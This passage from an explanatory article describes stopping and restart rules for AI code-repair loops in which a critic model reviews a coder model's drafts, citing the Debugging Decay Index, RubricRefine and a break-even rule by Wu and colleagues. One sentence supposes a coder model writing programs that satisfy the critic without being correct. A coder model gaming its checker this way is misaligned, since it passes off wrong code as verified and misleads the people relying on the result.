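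The harness can discard the draft and resample when repair stalls, for example when the same tests fail twice in a row or the coder returns nearly the same program. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) estimates how quickly a model's repairs become less effective and uses this to calculate when to clear the conversation and start again from the problem statement, within a total of six attempts. Starting again risks losing a draft that needed only one more change. It also can't supply missing context, and the coder may misread the specification in the same way.

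Some loops use the critic's own score to decide when to stop and which draft to submit. *RubricRefine* (2026) has a critic score each draft from 1 to 10 before any code runs. The loop stops when a draft gets full marks, when scores stop improving or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds, and submits the highest-scoring draft. This works without any tests, but if the critic overrates drafts with a certain kind of mistake, the loop will favor those drafts. Wu, Shen and colleagues warn that a critic's acceptance rate can keep rising while the share of correct programs falls. According to their formula, this can't happen while the critic's error rates stay fixed and it does better than chance. It becomes possible when those rates shift, for example if the coder starts writing programs that satisfy the critic without being correct.

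Wu and colleagues' rule stops when the estimated gain from another round is no longer positive. The harness collects several verdicts from the critic on each draft, calculates the chance that the draft is correct and compares it with the break-even point. In a deliberately difficult test on school mathematics problems, final accuracy was 60.6 points higher with this rule than with always repairing five times, and the rule averaged 0.72 repairs. But always repairing is a weak baseline, because in some of their recorded runs a revision broke almost 94% of correct answers.

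The rule also needs up to 300 labelled pairs of drafts and revisions to estimate the repair and regression rates. These can come from development cases, so the critic stays blind to the held-out answers. But the calculation treats repeated verdicts as independent, and a critic that misreads the specification once may misread it the same way every time. When the estimates are unreliable, Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the current draft unless a revision gets clearly better verdicts.

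Several of these rules work well together. For the second-largest function, the harness could allow one static review after the visible tests pass, but return the draft to the coder only if the critic quotes the requirement it violates and gives an input that shows the fault. The critic could quote the words about None and propose [7]. The harness would run the second draft on [7] and, when it crashed, request a revision. If the critic then objected to the third draft without giving such an input, the harness would submit that draft unchanged.
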